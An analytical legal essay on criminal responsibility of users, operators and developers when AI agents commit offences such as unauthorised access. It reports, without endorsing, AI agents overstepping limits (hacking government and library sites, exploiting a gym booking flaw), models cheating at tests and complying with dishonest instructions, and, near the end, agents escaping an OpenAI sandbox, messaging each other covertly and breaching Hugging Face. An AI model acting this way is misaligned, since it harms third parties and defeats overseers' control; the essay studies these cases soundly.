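A defence lawyer might reply that the rule also exists to be fair to the first person. Kennedy no longer controlled what happened once Bosque had the syringe, and a user may have just as little control over an AI agent's next step, much as Matthias argued about learning machines. However, a lack of control does not explain the cases. Pagett was responsible for the death caused by the officers' shots, although he had no control over them. Kennedy could predict almost perfectly what Bosque would do next, but he was not responsible for Bosque's death.

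California has taken a similar position in civil law. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) reports that a statute, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a standalone defence. Defendants can still dispute causation on other grounds.

### When the AI agent's choice is like a freak natural event

Events that involve no human choice can also break the link. In the Australian case *Hallett v R* (1969), a man left his unconscious victim at the edge of the sea, and the victim drowned. The court held that the ordinary movement of the water did not relieve the attacker of responsibility. It contrasted this with an extraordinary tidal wave that sweeps away a victim lying out of the sea's reach. Hart and Honoré call such an event a coincidence. The Model Penal Code similarly excludes some results that are "too remote or accidental" to bear on the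 accused's liability.

An AI agent's choice could be a coincidence in this sense without being a free act. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to tidy up a spreadsheet, and because of an error that nobody has seen before, it emails a death threat to a stranger. The threat would not have happened without the request, but it is as unrelated to tidying a spreadsheet as the tidal wave is to an assault.

So a person's free choice breaks the link even if everyone expected it, but an AI agent's choice can break it only if it was extraordinary. In Version B, the user remains a legal cause despite the AI agent's decision to break into the server, because breaking in is an obvious way to get unpublished prices by Friday. If the user had instead demanded the prices by any means from a private investigator, who then broke in, the investigator would be the perpetrator and the user at most an accessory.

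Whether the harm was foreseeable depends largely on how precisely a court describes the event. Many people could have predicted that an AI agent might sometimes go past a login page without permission, even though nobody could have predicted that the agent in version C would find that password and use it on that page. Yao discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Anat Lior to judge foreseeability at the more general level, so that a class of AI failures can be foreseeable even if the particular failure is not. Yao objects that this does not help a court divide fault between a user and a developer. The objection matters less in criminal law, which does not divide guilt in this way.

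A description can also be too general. Gleß and Weigend point out that a learning machine's unpredictability could mean either that its operator can foresee nothing or that its operator must expect everything. They reject the first conclusion, because a zoo director who lets a tiger out cannot excuse the resulting injuries by saying that tigers are unpredictable. The comparison is fair for someone who releases an AI agent they know to be dangerous, but less fair for a user who gives a routine errand to a product sold for errands. A court should therefore ask whether this kind of harm, arising in roughly this way, was extraordinary for an AI agent with this task and these permissions. The answer will change over time as published incidents make similar harm less surprising.

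Some statutes go further and hold a person responsible despite somebody else's free act. In *Empress Car* (1998), a company kept diesel in a tank with an unlocked tap, which an unknown person opened, letting the diesel run into a river. The House of Lords upheld the company's conviction for causing the pollution because such interference was an ordinary risk that the company should have guarded against. In *Kennedy*, the Lords declined to extend this reasoning to criminal law in general. But under a statute like the one in *Empress Car*, a company that let an AI agent operate the tank's valves would be unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the agent.

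### The German test of the danger created

German courts and scholars pay more attention to the danger the accused created than to the kind of decision that came between the accused's act and the harm. They attribute the harm to the accused if the law disapproves of that danger and the same danger materialized in the harm.

Gleß and Weigend illustrate this with the 2009 Winnenden school shooting case, in which a teenager used a pistol that his father had not locked away. A gun owner in that position can be guilty of negligent homicide even though somebody else deliberately fired the gun, because the rules on storing guns exist to prevent such shootings. If the killer had instead used the pistol as a club, the death would have come from a danger the storage rules don't address, and the owner would not be responsible for it. Most German scholars reject a general rule that a later intentional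 crime relieves an earlier careless person of responsibility. The German test is thus stricter than *Kennedy* on people who make somebody else's crime possible.

Suppose a user gives an AI agent a file of clients' passwords and turns off the step where it asks for approval. If the agent then uses one of those passwords to get into an account it should not enter, that is exactly the danger the user created. That danger does not include a thief stealing the laptop that runs the agent and hitting somebody with it.

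The test can also be more lenient, because the law does not disapprove of every risk. Gleß and Weigend compare some machine errors to branches that fall on people walking in the woods during a storm. Nobody is criminally responsible for such general risks of life. In 2014 they thought that search engines already belonged in this category, at least for intrusions on privacy, and that driverless cars might join it once they were a normal part of traffic. Those responsible for a car would then be liable only for avoidable faults in its design or programming.

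On this view, a user who gives a lawful task to an ordinary AI agent may not be responsible for a rare malfunction. As AI agents become more common, it becomes harder for users to call the agents' errors extraordinary under English law, but easier to call them a normal risk under the German argument. A weakness of the German argument is that a company with a website cannot avoid other people's AI agents the way a walker can avoid a storm by staying at home. Courts should therefore be slow to conclude that such companies have accepted the risk of a break-in.

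### Unexpected means and different ends

Criminal law has long had rules for excess, when someone carrying out a crime or task goes beyond what was asked. In an English case of the 1570s, John Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple on Alexander Archer's advice. She passed it to their young daughter, and Saunders let the child eat it. Saunders was guilty of murdering his daughter, but Archer was not an accessory to that murder because he had advised only the killing of the wife. Similarly, under *R v Jogee* (2016), a helper is not responsible for a death caused by an overwhelming act that nobody in the helper's position could have contemplated.

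Archer escaped liability because a responsible adult had decided to let someone other than the intended victim die. An AI agent is not a responsible adult, so the user does not automatically escape liability when the agent goes beyond its instructions. The user has to show that the agent's act was extraordinary, which is much harder if the agent was still pursuing what the user had asked for.

Open-ended instructions make it even harder for the user to argue that the agent's decision breaks the link. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) imagines a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months, and asks whether the instruction contains unstated limits. A decent person would understand that it does not authorise fraud. But a user who sets such a goal and leaves the method open can hardly call the agent's choice of a bad method a freak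 event.

Yao recounts a milder example that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Heyneman had not authorised the payment and could not afford it, but the AI agent was still pursuing the goal he had given it, though by unexpected means.

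In another of Yao's cases, an operator told a coding agent to find bugs in other people's software, propose corrections and write a blog. After the maintainer of one project rejected its contribution, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer. The attack seems to serve a different end from the one the operator set, since nobody had asked for revenge, but it could also be seen as a way to pressure the maintainer to accept the code.

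The line between means and ends can be so thin that the difference should count as evidence rather than as a separate legal test. If the AI agent in version A deletes the server's logs to hide the break-in, the deletion is plainly connected to the user's order. If it stays on the server to generate cryptocurrency for an unknown account, the prosecution must point to something in the instructions, the permissions or the agent's known behaviour that made this a realistic possibility. The blogging agent's operator had given it wide freedom to publish and did not review the post, so a hostile post was hardly extraordinary.

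### Yao's proposal based on shared plans

Yao offers a way to find where an AI agent departed from its task, drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that intentions are parts of plans. A plan commits a person over time, rules out some options and guides smaller decisions. When two people act together, each intends the joint activity and stays committed to it, their plans fit together, each responds to the other, and both know all this. Yao does not think AI agents meet these conditions, but they imitate cooperation well enough for users to trust them as partners and check them less.

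Yao divides interactions with AI into three types. In pure tool use, the person controls every step. In collaborative planning, either the person sets the goal and the AI system chooses the steps, or the system recommends a course of action and the person carries it out. In autonomous drift, the system changes its intermediate goals or takes unchecked steps without confirming them with the user. One task can pass through several of these types, and the interaction log shows where the type changed. Yao would also expect developers to build AI agents that check the limits of their task, confirm important steps and keep records.

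The proposal concerns tort law, which governs who pays compensation. Yao compares autonomous drift to "frolic and detour", the rule that an employer need not pay for harm an employee causes after leaving the job to pursue private purposes. The comparison is much weaker in criminal law, because an AI agent, unlike an employee on a frolic, cannot be guilty of a crime. Yao's category is also too broad to serve as a test of causation, since a predictable way to do what the user wanted can count as drift merely because the AI agent did not ask first. The log is still good evidence in a criminal trial, because it can show what the AI agent was trying to achieve and whether the user saw the departure in time to stop it.

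### Causation in version C

In Yao's terms, version C begins as collaborative planning and turns into drift when the AI agent logs in with the leaked password. Under English law, the user is still a legal cause of the break-in, because the agent's decision was neither the free act of a person nor extraordinary. The agent was looking for the rival's prices, met an obstacle and used a password it could find online. It went beyond the request, but its goal was still very close to what the user wanted. The person who leaked the password does not break the link either, because the leak had already happened. An American court applying the Model Penal Code's test would probably reach the same result.

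The answer would change if an outsider had planted instructions on the login page for visiting AI agents to use the password. The outsider would be a person who freely, deliberately and knowingly exploited the situation, which is the kind of act Hart and Honoré had in mind.

A German court might well decide version C in the user's favour, because asking an ordinary AI agent to read a public website does not create a legally disapproved danger. It might create one if the user had switched off the agent's safeguards or knew that it tended to ignore login pages. Even if causation is established, the user is guilty only if they had the required mental state, which is much harder to prove in version C.

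### How people attribute causality to AI

In England, the judge explains the law and the jury decides whether the accused caused the harm, so it matters how ordinary people think about causation when an AI system is involved. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments on this question with almost 700 people from Britain and the United States. Participants read about an AI system that hacked hundreds of bank accounts. They rated the user and the AI system from 0 to 100 on how far each had caused the losses, deserved blame and could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without each one's contribution.

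In the first experiment, 50 participants judged a case in which a user asked an AI system only to "generate money quickly" and the system itself chose hacking. On average, they gave the AI system a causality rating of 80 and the user 42.

The second experiment, with about 160 participants, compared three levels of AI autonomy. Each participant read one version of the story. The average ratings were:

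| What happened | Causality: user | Causality: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user ordered the hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The user mentioned wanting campaign funds and the AI chose both goal and method | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

When the user ordered the crime, as in version A, participants saw the user as the main cause even though the AI system carried it out. When the AI system chose the crime, which is closer to version C, they saw the AI system as the main cause. It made little difference whether the user had asked for money or only mentioned wanting it.

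The other three experiments had about 160 participants each. In one, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI system gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. Participants rated the human as the main cause, even when the AI system had explicitly ordered the crime. In another, they added a developer who had released the AI system either despite alarming security test results or without running the tests. Participants considered the developer a major cause in both cases. Adding the developer lowered participants' ratings of the user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI system.

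In the last experiment, the researchers described the AI system as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the user's causality rating was 25, compared with 51 in the second experiment, even though the user had done exactly the same thing in both stories.

These results suggest that "the AI did it" could appeal to jurors, particularly if the defence can also point to a careless developer, but they do not show that the argument is legally sound. A user rated 42 could still be guilty, because the law requires only that the user's conduct was more than a minimal cause, and the AI system can be a cause as well. It also makes no legal difference whether a witness describes the software as one system or two. The participants heard no evidence or legal directions, and all the stories concerned a bank hack in which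 the AI system's reasons were beyond dispute. In a real trial, the judge would have to tell the jury that an AI agent's decision does not by itself relieve the user of responsibility.

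## What must the person have intended or foreseen?

A user who caused a break-in is guilty only if they also had the mental state the offence requires. This is easy to prove in version A, because the user ordered the break-in. It is harder in version B, where the user demanded the rival's prices by Friday and said it did not matter how the coding agent got them, but never asked for a crime. In England the outcome depends mainly on whether the user knew there was no lawful way to get the prices, or wanted a break-in if there was none. German law is stricter, because it is enough that the user saw a break-in as a real possibility and accepted it. In version C, the user asked only for public prices and committed no hacking offence in either country.

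### Purpose and virtual certainty

A person acts with purpose if they are trying to bring something about, even if they are unlikely to succeed. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 3 guidance on answering questions in the book*, a set of model answers for law students, discusses Peter, who sets out to kill Olive by a method he thinks unlikely to work. Olive dies, and Peter intended to kill her despite his doubts about the method. By the same reasoning, a user who orders a coding agent to carry out a break-in intends the break-in even if they expect the agent to refuse.

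In English law a jury can also find that the accused intended a result they did not want. In the leading case, *R v. Woollin* (1998), a father lost his temper and threw his baby son onto a hard surface, killing him. According to the case summary *Regina v Woollin*, a person can intend an unwanted result if it was virtually certain to follow from their actions, barring some unforeseen intervention, and they realised this. The trial judge had told the jury that a "substantial risk" was enough. Legum's summary of *R v. Woollin* quotes Lord Steyn's objection that this phrase blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and so between murder and manslaughter. The House of Lords replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter.

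Suppose a user tells an AI agent to copy a rival's entire website within a minute, knowing that so much traffic is virtually certain to knock the site offline. The user wants only the pages, but a jury could find that they intended the outage too, because they knew it was virtually certain. If the agent often slows down by itself when a website is overloaded, the outage is no longer virtually certain, and the user is at most reckless. An AI agent's unpredictability makes it harder to prove intent from what the user foresaw, but it does not help a user whose purpose was to cause the harm.

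Coco would also infer intent if a person uses an AI system knowing that it will inevitably cause an unlawful result. The prosecution would have to show that the person knew how the system was likely to behave, and Coco expects this to prevent many prosecutions for international crimes.

### Accepting a risk and taking one

The threshold for intent is lower in Germany. A person acts with conditional intent (*dolus eventualis*) if they regard the offence as a real possibility and accept it. About a century ago, the criminal lawyer Reinhard Frank suggested that courts ask whether the person's attitude was, in effect, "whatever happens, I'm going ahead". Someone who sees the same danger but seriously trusts that nothing will go wrong is only negligent.

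Recklessness in England and the United States, unlike conditional intent in Germany, does not require the person to accept the possible harm. A user may know that their AI agent sometimes guesses passwords but sincerely hope that it will not do so this time. If running the agent is an unreasonable risk, the user can be reckless in England but lacks conditional intent in Germany. However, conditional intent is enough for most German offences that require intent, including data espionage, while recklessness is not enough for the basic English hacking offence.

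Conditional intent is harder to establish when the user barely understands the AI agent. Sachoulidou (2024), in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, explains that intent has two parts, knowledge and will, and that a user may not know enough about a system's inner workings to foresee what it will do. Sachoulidou cites the German scholar Susanne Beck, who doubts that a general awareness that AI might cause some damage is enough for intent. That doubt is justified for a user who knows only that AI makes mistakes, but much less convincing for one who saw the same agent guess a password the week before.

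The International Criminal Court normally requires more than conditional intent or recklessness. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, which requires intent and knowledge, covers an unwanted consequence only if the person is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In 2009, judges in the case against the Congolese politician and militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba held that this wording excludes people who foresee only that a consequence might occur.

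The mental state required could decide the case of the general Coco describes, who deploys a weapon despite knowing that it has mistaken civilians for combatants. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for the war crime of attacking civilians, so the general could be guilty under its case law. Under article 30 of the Rome Statute, knowing about earlier mistakes is not enough unless the general was practically certain that the weapon would make more.

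It may also matter whether the Court considers one strike or a whole campaign. Suppose the weapon makes this mistake in 1 per cent of strikes, each independent of the others. The general can be 99 per cent confident that any one strike will avoid this mistake. Over 500 strikes, however, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or more than 99 per cent. A general who authorises all 500 in one order can hardly claim to have expected no mistakes, although a court might still require knowledge about a particular strike. The same difficulty arises when a user gives an AI agent 500 errands at once.

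### Negligence

Negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have noticed, and Sachoulidou argues that this standard must vary with a person's role and tasks. A court should therefore not expect a user to know what a developer knows from testing. Laws and technical standards, such as those under the EU's AI Act, will help define reasonable care. Sachoulidou reports a concern that companies that help write these standards may keep them cheap to follow.

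People who supervise an AI system bear more responsibility for the harm it causes. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Just Security reports that prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the backup driver, who had been watching a streaming service. Someone who promises to supervise an AI agent and then doesn't pay attention is in a similar position. Sachoulidou notes other scholars' fair objection that supervision means little without real control. People lose concentration when they watch a machine that nearly always works, and an AI agent may act too fast for anyone to step in.

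Sachoulidou notes that scholars expect most criminal cases about AI to involve negligence. Many countries punish negligent killing or injury, so this is plausible for cars and factory robots. It is less plausible for AI agents that work online, because a conviction for hacking, theft or fraud normally requires more than carelessness.

### Deliberate ignorance

Some users will try to avoid knowing what their agents do. The user in version B might tell the coding agent to deliver the prices but never to mention where they came from. The Model Penal Code treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge when a person is aware of a high probability that a fact exists, but the drafters meant existing facts, not future results. When the user gives the order, the agent has not yet broken into anything, so there is no existing break-in for the rule to apply to.

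The user can still be deliberately ignorant of facts that already exist. If they strongly suspect that the prices are only on the rival's private server and avoid checking, a court can treat them as knowing it. Once the AI agent has entered the server, the break-in is an existing fact too. If the user then suspects what is happening, mutes the agent's messages and asks for more prices, a court can treat them as knowing where those prices will come from.

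### Version B

In England, the Computer Misuse Act expressly provides that the intent required for unauthorised access need not be directed at any particular data or computer. The user in version B can therefore be guilty even if they never thought of that server, but the prosecution must still prove that the user intended unauthorised access to something.

If the user knew the prices existed only on the rival's private systems, they should be convicted. They wanted data that the agent could get only by unauthorised access, and someone who wants an end and knows there is only one means to it intends that means. It would not matter that the coding agent might have refused or failed, because the access was part of what the user was trying to achieve.

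A user may instead have thought a lawful source existed, such as a customer willing to share a quotation. If they wanted the agent to break in if that source failed, they had a conditional plan to commit a crime. English courts generally treat such a plan as intent, much as they treated the agreement in *R v Jackson* to shoot a friend if he was convicted.

English and German law differ on a user who expected the agent to find a lawful source but realised that it might break in and did not care. An English court should acquit this user of unauthorised access because they were only reckless. A German court could convict them of data espionage, because "it doesn't matter how" comes close to Frank's description of conditional intent. The better view is that the user committed the offence "themselves", using the agent as a tool, because they accepted the break-in as one way of carrying out their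 order. A user who never considered that the agent might break in is not guilty in either country.

The words alone rarely show which of these users the defendant is. People often say "whatever it takes" to colleagues without meaning that they should commit a crime. A jury would need to know how such prices usually become available, whether the user had already tried to get them lawfully, and how the user reacted when a confidential list arrived. The case for intent is strong if the user had spent a month failing to find the prices, then received all of them and asked no questions.

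### How vague instructions affect honesty

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested what people do when they can get a dishonest result without explicitly asking for it. In the first study, 597 participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported.

Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program do it. They either wrote a rule for each number, chose example data for the program to learn from, or set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second study, with 801 participants, let people choose whether to use the program. The results were very similar:

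| How the participant reported or delegated | Participants who chose honesty |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | about 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules | about 75% |
| Chose example data | about 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | about 15% |

The less explicitly participants had to ask for a lie, the more of them arranged for one. Participants' honesty on the dial also stayed low when the researchers changed its labels to mention only profit and not accuracy.

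Version B is closer to a later experiment, in which 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language. Participants said that about 25 per cent of their instructions asked for some dishonesty, far below the figure for the dial. They did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked people. Some only hinted at what they wanted. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the AI to do what it thought right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

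The larger difference was in how people and machines responded to the instructions. The researchers gave them to human participants and to four AI models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also ran a tax game, in which participants reported their earnings for a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. Humans complied with about 25 to 40 per cent of the requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models complied with about 95 per cent in the die game and 60 per cent in the tax game.

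Companies have since replaced these models, and lying about a die roll for a few cents is very different from hacking, so the experiments cannot show how many users would welcome a break-in. They do suggest that a court should not assume a vague instruction is innocent, and that replacing an employee with an AI agent removes a safeguard, because the employee is more likely to refuse.

The most effective way to stop the models from cheating was to add an explicit prohibition to the end of the participant's instructions. A user in version B could similarly tell the coding agent to use only public sources. That instruction would make a break-in less likely and would be good evidence that the user did not intend one. Conversely, a user who chooses an AI agent because it has a record of breaking rules gives the prosecution evidence of intent. In another experiment, Köbis and colleagues showed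 participants how various agents had reported earlier rolls, and participants preferred the dishonest agents.

### Hallevy's second model

Under Hallevy's second model, users and programmers would be responsible for some crimes they did not intend. The model adapts an American rule about accomplices. As Kingston explains, a person who helps or encourages a criminal scheme can also be guilty of a further crime that was its natural and probable consequence, if they knew some criminal scheme was under way.

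Hallevy argues that if somebody programs a robot to rob a bank and it kills a customer who resists, the programmer is liable for the killing as though they had intended it. If the programmer or user had no criminal purpose but should have foreseen the offence, Hallevy would hold them liable only for an offence of negligence.

Kingston retells Hallevy's example of a robot in a Japanese motorcycle factory that supposedly identified a worker as a threat to its mission and pushed him into a machine. The real accident, in 1981, involved an industrial robot incapable of such reasoning, so it is a better example of unsafe machinery than of an AI system choosing to commit a crime.

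The rule is controversial even when everyone involved is human, because it allows a person to be convicted of a crime that requires intent when they only should have foreseen that crime. The Model Penal Code rejects it, and California abolished it for murder in 2018. The rule also requires someone else to be guilty of the further crime, which an AI agent cannot be.

The model also adds little to the price-list example. In version C there was no criminal scheme, so the user could be liable only for an offence of negligence, and unauthorised access is not one. Kingston similarly argues that prosecutors may be unable to use offences that require knowledge when people built a system for a lawful purpose. In version B the model applies only if the user already intended some crime, which is the point in dispute. It would matter most in version A, for example if the coding agent also wiped the server,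 but whether the user was reckless about the damage is a fairer test than whether the damage was "natural and probable".

### The exact act or only its kind?

People seldom foresee a crime in every detail, and the law does not require them to. The California case *People v. Knoller* shows what the law does require. Marjorie Knoller and her husband owned two large, aggressive dogs. According to Just Security, the dogs had threatened people or other dogs, or been out of control, about 30 times, and Knoller had ignored advice to muzzle and train them. She admitted that she was not strong enough to hold them. The dogs later killed a neighbour in the hallway of her apartment building.

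The courts disagreed about what risk Knoller had to be aware of to be guilty of second-degree murder. The trial judge required awareness of a high probability of death, while the appeal court thought awareness of a risk of serious injury was enough. The California Supreme Court chose a test between the two, requiring awareness that her conduct endangered another person's life. None required her to foresee which neighbour the dogs would attack, or when.

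For AI agents, the risk the user foresaw should be described in similar detail, as it should for causation. A user is reckless about hacking only if they realised that the agent might enter a system without permission when the lawful route was blocked. Knowing that agents "make mistakes" is too general, just as knowing that dogs can be a nuisance would not have been enough against Knoller.

A jury may acquit even when there is good evidence that the defendant knew of the danger. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire. They argued that executives had known about the defect and left it in place to save money, but the jury acquitted the company.

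### AI agents that tried to hack websites while looking up data

What a user should foresee depends partly on what AI agents have already done in public. On 23 September 2026 the research organisation Transluce published *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI agents that had tried to hack websites during ordinary research tasks. The report is based on the records of a public service that checks web addresses for security threats. AI agents had been using the service to get around limits on their internet access.

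The records showed three hacking attempts. On 25 and 26 May the agents targeted the University of New Mexico's digital library, and on 28 May they targeted Data USA, a provider of public statistics. On 20 and 21 June they targeted the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency. Each time, they had first tried and failed to get the data by normal means. Cable and colleagues linked the second and third attempts to a group of agents that OpenAI had confirmed as its own. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI confirmed all three.

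Cable and colleagues saw no sign that any of the attempts had succeeded, but warned that their records were incomplete. The Australian government, however, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to non-public government information, according to *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026). Both accounts can be true, since the service's public records would not show everything that happened on the government's own computers.

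A week later, the researchers described two more failed attempts in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). They found that agents had sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website on 17 June, including a crude attempt to bypass its filters. The agents seem to have been answering a test question about school counsellors and bullying in four states. Other agents, which the researchers did not confidently attribute to OpenAI, had tried to hack Library and Archives Canada while looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911.

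OpenAI also disclosed unexpected activity on other US government websites, where its models had accessed public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026). The company found no use of the Commission's credentials and no access to the Commission's non-public information.

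These incidents closely resemble version C because in each one, an AI agent had an ordinary task, met an obstacle and tried to get past it unlawfully. But the agents appear to have been OpenAI's own, and at least some seem to have been working on test questions rather than for customers. The incidents are therefore better evidence of what OpenAI could foresee than of what a customer should expect from a finished product.

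In an earlier Australian case, described in *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026), an ordinary user called Andrew asked an AI agent to book him a place in a popular gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking software that let it reserve classes months too early, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. Andrew had not asked for that. On 11 August the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government's cyber-security agency, responded by warning the public that AI agents may find shortcuts that achieve a goal but conflict with what the user wanted. It advised people to give agents only low-risk tasks and to review and approve what they do.

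Tests had also given warnings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that in July the UK's AI Security Institute said every model it had tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. Cheating in a test is a sign that a model may ignore limits to finish a task, though it is not the same as breaking into somebody's server.

This evidence matters most for negligence, because a reasonable user in December 2026 should know more about AI agents than one in January. For recklessness, the prosecution must prove that this particular user was aware of the danger, and a government warning does not prove awareness if the user never read it. A security professional will find it harder to deny having heard the news than a pensioner who uses an AI agent to book train tickets. The evidence hardly affects intent under English law, because a few known incidents among a vast number of tasks do not make a break-in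 virtually certain.

The attempts took place in May and June, but Transluce's report did not appear until September. A user who ran an AI agent in July could not have learned of the attempts from the report. OpenAI could have known about them earlier if it had checked its own records.

### Version C and other offences

The user in version C wanted the prices on a public website and did not intend unauthorised access. An English court should therefore acquit the user of that offence, even if they had read about the OpenAI incidents and were careless or reckless in leaving the agent unsupervised. In Germany the user is guilty only if they took the possibility of a break-in seriously and accepted it, and a routine request does not suggest that they did. Negligence is not enough, because German law punishes it only where a statute provides for it, and the statute on data espionage does not.

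The user's mental state can change later. If they read that the AI agent logged in with somebody else's password and then ask it to fetch next month's prices the same way, they are ordering it to break in, as in version A.

The result may also be different if the break-in causes other harm. Suppose the coding agent's intrusion in version B crashes the rival's server. Section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer, and recklessness about the impairment is enough, but the accused must still know that the act is unauthorised. A user who intended the break-in can therefore be guilty of this more serious offence without wanting the crash, while a user who only foresaw a possible break-in probably cannot.

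Now suppose the server also controls medicine deliveries, and a patient dies because of the crash. In Germany, ordinary negligence is enough for negligent homicide, but the user must have been able to foresee such a death. In England, gross negligence manslaughter requires a serious and obvious risk of death, among other things. Nobody who asks for a price list would normally foresee that risk, so the user in version C should be acquitted in both countries. An operator who connects an AI agent to a hospital's systems without testing it is much more likely to be convicted.

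### Which records can prove a mental state?

Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. A hint to a colleague over lunch, for example, may leave no trace. A user's prompts are usually the best evidence of what the user wanted, particularly if they include several attempts at the same request. If a user asks for a break-in, is refused, and then writes "get them however you like", the first request shows what the user meant by the second.

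Approvals can show that the user knew about a step, but only if the approval screen described it. In guidance published in July 2026, ASD advised organisations to set approval points for riskier activities and to log what their AI agents do. A log of the agent's actions doesn't record the user's thoughts, so prosecutors will also want to know when the user opened it and what they did next. An AI agent's note that "the user wants me to log in" is weak evidence of the user's intent, because it shows only how the agent interpreted the request.

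Warnings the user ignored are especially useful for proving recklessness, as they were against Knoller. If the AI agent reports that it used a stranger's password and the user tells it to carry on, that exchange is far stronger evidence than a general warning in the terms of service.

Records can also protect an innocent user or expose a false excuse. Kingston recounts the case of a British teenager accused of flooding a computer system with traffic. He said that a Trojan, a malicious program hidden on his computer, had carried out the attack and then erased itself. The jury could not rule this out and acquitted him. A user may now say that an AI agent acted on its own initiative. If the operator has kept the prompts on its own servers, investigators can check that claim even after the user has wiped their computer.

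### Does the law reward users who know little?

Users, like operators that do not monitor their AI agents, may seem better off knowing little. Sachoulidou cites Alice Giannini and Jonathan Kwik, who warn that users may lose the motivation to learn about their AI systems if the knowledge makes them easier to convict. Coco describes a related disagreement about how much users must know. One standard would require an advanced understanding of how the system works, which would be an unreasonable burden for most people. The other would consider what they knew about its likely effects in the setting where they used it. The second standard is better for AI agents, because a user can know that an agent ignores login pages without knowing anything about neural networks.

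The objection that fault requirements reward ignorance is strongest for recklessness, since a person who never thought about a danger did not consciously disregard it. It is weaker for negligence, because a court can ask what a reasonable user would have found out. Legislatures could therefore reduce the reward for ignorance by creating more negligence offences or, going further, strict liability offences. But this would also punish people who made an honest mistake with a product its seller described as safe.

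The incentive to stay ignorant is also smaller than it looks, because knowing about a danger does not by itself make a person reckless. A user who learns that AI agents sometimes try to get past login pages can tell the agent to use only public sources, keep passwords away from it and require approval before it logs in anywhere. A user who takes these precautions is less likely to be taking an unreasonable risk than one who takes none. Ignorance therefore mainly benefits users who would have done nothing about the danger if they had known of it.

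## Who answers when nobody told the AI agent to break the law?

In version C, the user asked for public prices and the AI agent logged in with a stranger's password. The user is not guilty of hacking, and the operator and developer usually have even less connection to the offence. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had built the models, configured the agents and given them their task, so it was developer, operator and user at once. A prosecutor would still struggle to convict anyone of hacking, because the American offence requires intent and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the break-in. Criminal law also punishes some people for failing to prevent harm, but most of those rules apply only when a subordinate is guilty or the offence does not require intent. California has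 sued OpenAI under civil law, which requires less.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The AI agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. OpenAI (2026), which disclosed the breach on 21 July, said that the test prompts models to attempt advanced attacks and that it had switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks to measure the models' full abilities. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had therefore told them to hack, but only practice targets.

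The agents ran on two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to the public with its safeguards on. The other, a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, did most of the damage. OpenAI said in its technical report of 26 August that it had trained the prototype to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

The agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in a service that supplied them with software packages. They also used the service to leave each other messages. Once online, they inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test. They used login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, along with flaws in the platform, to reach parts of its internal systems and copy private code. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had also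 accessed five customer datasets. California says there were about 700 agents.

OpenAI's report describes several warning signs before the breach:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | AI agents in training reach the internet through the package service. Around this time, a team at OpenAI notices forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | An alert leads security staff to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advise that it need not stop. |
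| 5 July | Staff find that agents have gained administrator control of the package service, and take it offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through a separate flaw. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the break-in, and it informs Hugging Face. |
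| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the breach to the public. |

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

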